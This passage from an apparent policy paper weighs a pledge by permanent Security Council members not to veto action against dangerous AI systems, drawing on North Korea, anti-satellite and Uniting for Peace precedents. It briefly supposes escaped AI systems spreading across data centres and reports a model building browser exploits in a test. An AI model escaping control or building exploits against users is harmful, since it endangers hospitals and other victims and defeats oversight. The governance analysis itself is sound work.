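Developers also lose control over where a model runs once they publish its weights. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published weights. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. If a gang in a third state used such a model against hospitals in another country, the Council could order the gang's servers offline but could not recall the copies that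 other people had already downloaded.

None of the three versions formally considers where the harm occurs, though this would affect how members vote. Russia, for example, would have less reason to protect a host government if the AI system were also shutting down Russian hospitals. A pledge therefore matters most when the victims are in countries that the protecting power cares little about or regards as enemies.

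The next table shows some combinations. Under a Franco-British pledge, the likely blocker could stop the Council in all of them.

| Built in | Runs in | Harm falls in | Likely blocker | All five, self-exempting | American–Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | Australia | United States | Blocked | Blocked |
| United States | Gulf state | India | United States | Open | Open |
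| China | State close to Russia | Europe | Russia | Open | Blocked |
| United States, then stolen by a gang | China | United States | China | Blocked | Open, if the gang has no state backing |
| China | Twenty countries, including the United States | Worldwide | United States | Open outside the five | Open outside the United States and China |

In the last case, the sponsors would need two drafts, one about the third states and one about the United States, so that an American veto would stop only the second. They would also need to know where the copies were. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the sixty-odd largest AI data centres hold only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power. An escaped system could well be in one of the many smaller sites.

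### North Korea and the durability of restraint

The estimate assumes that signatories keep their promise even after they fall out with each other. North Korea is a good test because it has two protectors with vetoes, and for years neither used a veto to protect it.

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. It adopted nine more sanctions resolutions by the end of 2017, all unanimously. China and Russia often weakened the drafts before the vote but did not block them.

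The last of these, resolution 2397 of December 2017, came close to a promise about a future vote. In it, the Council said it would further restrict North Korea's oil supply if the country tested another nuclear weapon or intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed its intercontinental missile tests in early 2022. On 26 May the United States called a vote on a draft that would have cut the country's yearly limit on crude oil imports from four million barrels to three million. Thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it, arguing that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to negotiations.

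This is discouraging for an AI pledge. China and Russia had voted for the clause, it was part of a binding resolution, and its trigger was easy to check. But their relations with the United States had become much worse since 2017, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the vote. An AI pledge would be voluntary and its trigger would be harder to verify, so states might well break it sooner.

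The 2017 clause committed the Council as a whole to act, so China and Russia could each say they had never promised to accept that particular draft. A pledge by each signatory not to vote against a covered draft would leave less room for this excuse.

The sanctions outlasted the promise to extend them. They had no end date, so China and Russia could not lift them without Western consent, although in 2024 Russia shut down the panel that monitored them. If the permanent members ever agree on AI, they should therefore immediately adopt what they can, such as a binding duty to report escaped systems, and rely on promises about later votes only for the rest.

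### The anti-satellite moratorium

A leading power can also start a voluntary norm on its own. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out missile tests that destroy satellites. Five months earlier, a Russian test had left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The American promise required no treaty or inspections, and it did not cover other ways of attacking satellites, such as lasers.

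The United States' pledge not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests spread quickly among its allies. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the commitment, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions.

Only four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile, however, and by the end of 2023 only one of them, the United States, had made the promise. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008. China and Russia voted against the Assembly's resolution, and India abstained. As with the atrocity pledges, most of the states that made the promise had little to give up.

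It also did not lead to agreement in the Council on other space weapons. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and China abstained.

The moratorium is still a useful model for the United States, because an American promise on AI would matter even if no other state copied it. The American veto is the only obstacle to some resolutions, and a promise not to use it to protect third states would remove that obstacle. The promise not to destroy satellites, by comparison, does nothing about Russian debris. Washington could make the AI promise without a summit, and it would probably achieve more than a hundred signatures from states without a veto.

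### Gains outside the vote

A pledge could be useful even if the Council never votes on an AI emergency. One likely gain is an agreed definition of such an emergency. The American–Chinese incident channel still seemed to lack a reporting threshold in November 2026, and the two governments could borrow one from a Franco-British text without endorsing the rest. Britain could also take the definition to the G20 in 2027. It would spread more easily if it did not mention the Security Council because, as the Stimson Center points out, UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

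Practice in certifying emergencies is probably worth more, and it requires no concession from any permanent member. Every three months, the three teams proposed earlier could take a recent incident, look only at the evidence available on its first day, and decide within 24 hours whether it met the trigger. After three years they would have made twelve decisions, enough to reveal a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent but too few to measure one of 5 per cent. The teams would also learn which companies answer their questions.

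A partial pledge would probably make a veto only a little harder to defend in public. If the emergency were in a third state, critics could quote the signatory's own promise, and a certified finding would make the danger harder to deny. If it were at home, though, the self-exemption could make a veto easier to defend, because the government could point to a clause that the other signatories had accepted. Drafters who want to avoid this could keep the exemption but state that using it still counts as a veto, which the government must explain to the General Assembly.

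### "Uniting for Peace"

The General Assembly can also act when a veto has stopped the Council. Its best-known procedure for this is "Uniting for Peace", which it created on 3 November 1950 to get around the deadlock over the Korean War. If the permanent members' disagreement keeps the Council from doing its job, the Assembly is to consider the matter immediately and may recommend collective measures.

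Either the Council or the Assembly can start the procedure. Any nine Council members can refer the matter to the Assembly, and nobody can veto the referral because it is a procedural decision. A majority of the Assembly's members can also call an emergency special session themselves. If the Assembly is not already meeting, the session can open within 24 hours. The Assembly's recommendations need the support of two thirds of the members present and voting. Security Council Report counts eight referrals by the Council, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and five sessions that the Assembly called itself, most recently in 1997.

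The Assembly can only recommend measures. It has recommended the use of force under the Uniting for Peace procedure only once, over Korea in 1951, and scholars disagree about whether that recommendation added anything to what the Council had already decided. The procedure is also less necessary than it was in 1950, because the Assembly now meets throughout the year and often discusses crises that are also before the Council.

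In an AI emergency, a recommendation might be enough to isolate a system, though not to make its host switch it off. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets a state suspend its communication links with another country if it notifies the other members. Governments could therefore cut their own links to the servers without a Council order, and an Assembly vote would help them justify doing so. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, some of it presumably abroad. These companies could also disconnect their own machines in a third state if their government or customers pressed them hard enough.

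A pledge would give the Assembly better grounds to act quickly. Sponsors could cite the certifiers' finding to delegates who doubted that there was an emergency, and could reuse the draft resolution that the Council had failed to adopt. A scope clause would have kept that draft fairly narrow, which should make a two-thirds majority easier to reach. Even so, the Assembly took six days to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, and a fast-moving AI system could spread to many more countries in that time.

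The Assembly can also create bodies that outlast the crisis. In December 2016, when the Council was divided over Syria, the Assembly set up a team to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. It could similarly create a permanent office to investigate AI incidents, and no permanent member of the Council could veto the office's mandate. The office would still need companies and governments to cooperate.

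### Harms and replies

The most obvious harm of a partial pledge is that it would entrench a double standard. Under the five-power text, every resolution the pledge saved from a veto would be an order about a country outside the five, even though the five have roughly 84 per cent of the computing power. Friedrich Ebert Stiftung's *Preventing Mass Atrocity Crimes* (2018), from an event on the atrocity pledges that year, raises the question of whether veto restraint serves the UN's members if it strengthens the permanent members' privilege. The same doubt applies here, because a government that gives up its veto only when others bear the burden can present itself as responsible while keeping all the protection it wants for itself.

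Defenders of the pledge can reply that the veto already protects only some third states. A poor country without a powerful friend is exposed to Council orders today. The pledge would take the veto's protection away from friends of the five permanent members too. That would make third states more equal with each other, though it would not narrow the gap between them and the five. I find no flaw in this argument, but it will not much reassure governments that lose a protector.

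Better terms would help more. Wasil and colleagues note that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports its members' peaceful chemistry. A pledge could likewise promise technical help to any host government that asks for it before the Council votes.

Powerful states could also use the pledge selectively. The United States might press for an order about a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia and ignore a similar danger in an American-owned one nearby. Certifiers can reject a false alarm, but they cannot make anyone sponsor a draft about a real emergency. One remedy is for the certifiers to send every positive finding to the Council with the model resolution attached, so that any member can put it to the vote.

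With a Franco-British pledge, I worry less about false reassurance than about the double standard, because few people would mistake the pledge for a working emergency plan. False reassurance would be my greater worry if all five permanent members signed.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed the banned weapons until defectors exposed the programme, according to Wasil and colleagues. A broken veto pledge would be public immediately, but governments could keep the pledge perfectly and still leave Council action blocked in most emergencies. Officials should therefore publish the exemption alongside the pledge, and companies and governments should plan as if no Council order will come.

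A partial pledge could also reduce the pressure for binding rules, which the Council has shown are possible. Under its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal, the old sanctions would return thirty days after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, but none could veto their return. The sanctions returned this way in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute the legality of this. Under a similar resolution on AI, an order to disconnect a certified system could take effect automatically unless the Council voted to stop it.

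All five permanent members would have to accept that resolution once, which is far less likely than a partial pledge. The atrocity pledges do not seem to have weakened demands for reform. Seven years after the pledges, the General Assembly began debating every veto, and in 2024 world leaders promised further talks on limiting the veto's use. An automatic order would also need a definition of an AI emergency and a body to certify that one exists, and states could develop both under a pledge.

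The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan argues that vetoes which block action on atrocity crimes can violate international law, and Security Council Report describes her proposal to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Other analysts doubt that international law limits the veto in this way. A written exemption would make a similar argument about AI harder, because all five permanent members would have reserved the right to veto. The American–Chinese version would avoid some of this damage if it said nothing about domestic AI systems.

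### Signs of success or failure

A real emergency may not come for decades, so governments need other ways to judge the pledge. The number of signatures is a poor measure, because most signatories have no veto. By about 2030, these signs would be more informative:

- The United States, China or Russia has signed, or has publicly promised not to shield a third state in an AI emergency.
- The American–Chinese channel, or another agreement that includes both countries, uses a written threshold for incidents.
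- The certifiers have completed several exercises within the 24-hour limit and published their mistakes. If they have no budget or no members, the pledge is probably empty.
- A signatory has abstained on a milder AI resolution, such as a request for activity logs, and has said that it did so because of the pledge despite a specific objection.
- Signatories have given themselves the legal power to carry out a disconnection order at home.
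- An independent group keeps a record of veto threats, as Security Council Report suggests for the Council in general, and finds fewer threats against drafts on AI. Frequent private threats would be a bad sign even if nobody had cast a veto.
- No signatory has stretched its exemption from its territory to its companies or its allies. One such claim that the other signatories let pass would do more damage than several missing signatures.
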